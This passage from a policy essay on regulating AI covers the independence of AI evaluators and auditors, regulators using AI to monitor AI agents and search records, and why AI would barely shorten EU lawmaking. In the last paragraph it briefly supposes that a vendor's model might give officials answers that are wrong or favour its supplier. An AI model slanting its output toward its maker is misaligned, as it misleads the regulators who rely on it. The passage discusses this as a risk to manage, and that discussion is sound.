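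AI evaluators would face similar problems. Anthropic's redactions already limit what METR can publish. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. Evaluators would be more useful if a regulator chose and paid them, and they could report to it without the company's permission. The nuclear regulator also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors do not grow too close to its staff.

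Officials could also use AI themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to use it safely in policymaking. One of them, Dawn Song, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people can no longer monitor the work of AI agents by themselves and need AI to do it, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). Inspectors could use such tools to search far more records than they could read themselves.

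AI would speed up lawmaking much less, because most of the time goes on consultation, negotiation and votes. If analysis and drafting took a fifth of the EU's 63 months and AI did both instantly, the process would still take about 50 months. Officials would also depend on products from the companies they regulate, and might not notice when an answer was wrong or favoured the supplier. They could limit that risk by using models from several suppliers and relying on AI mainly for work they can check, such as finding a figure that a company left out of its report.
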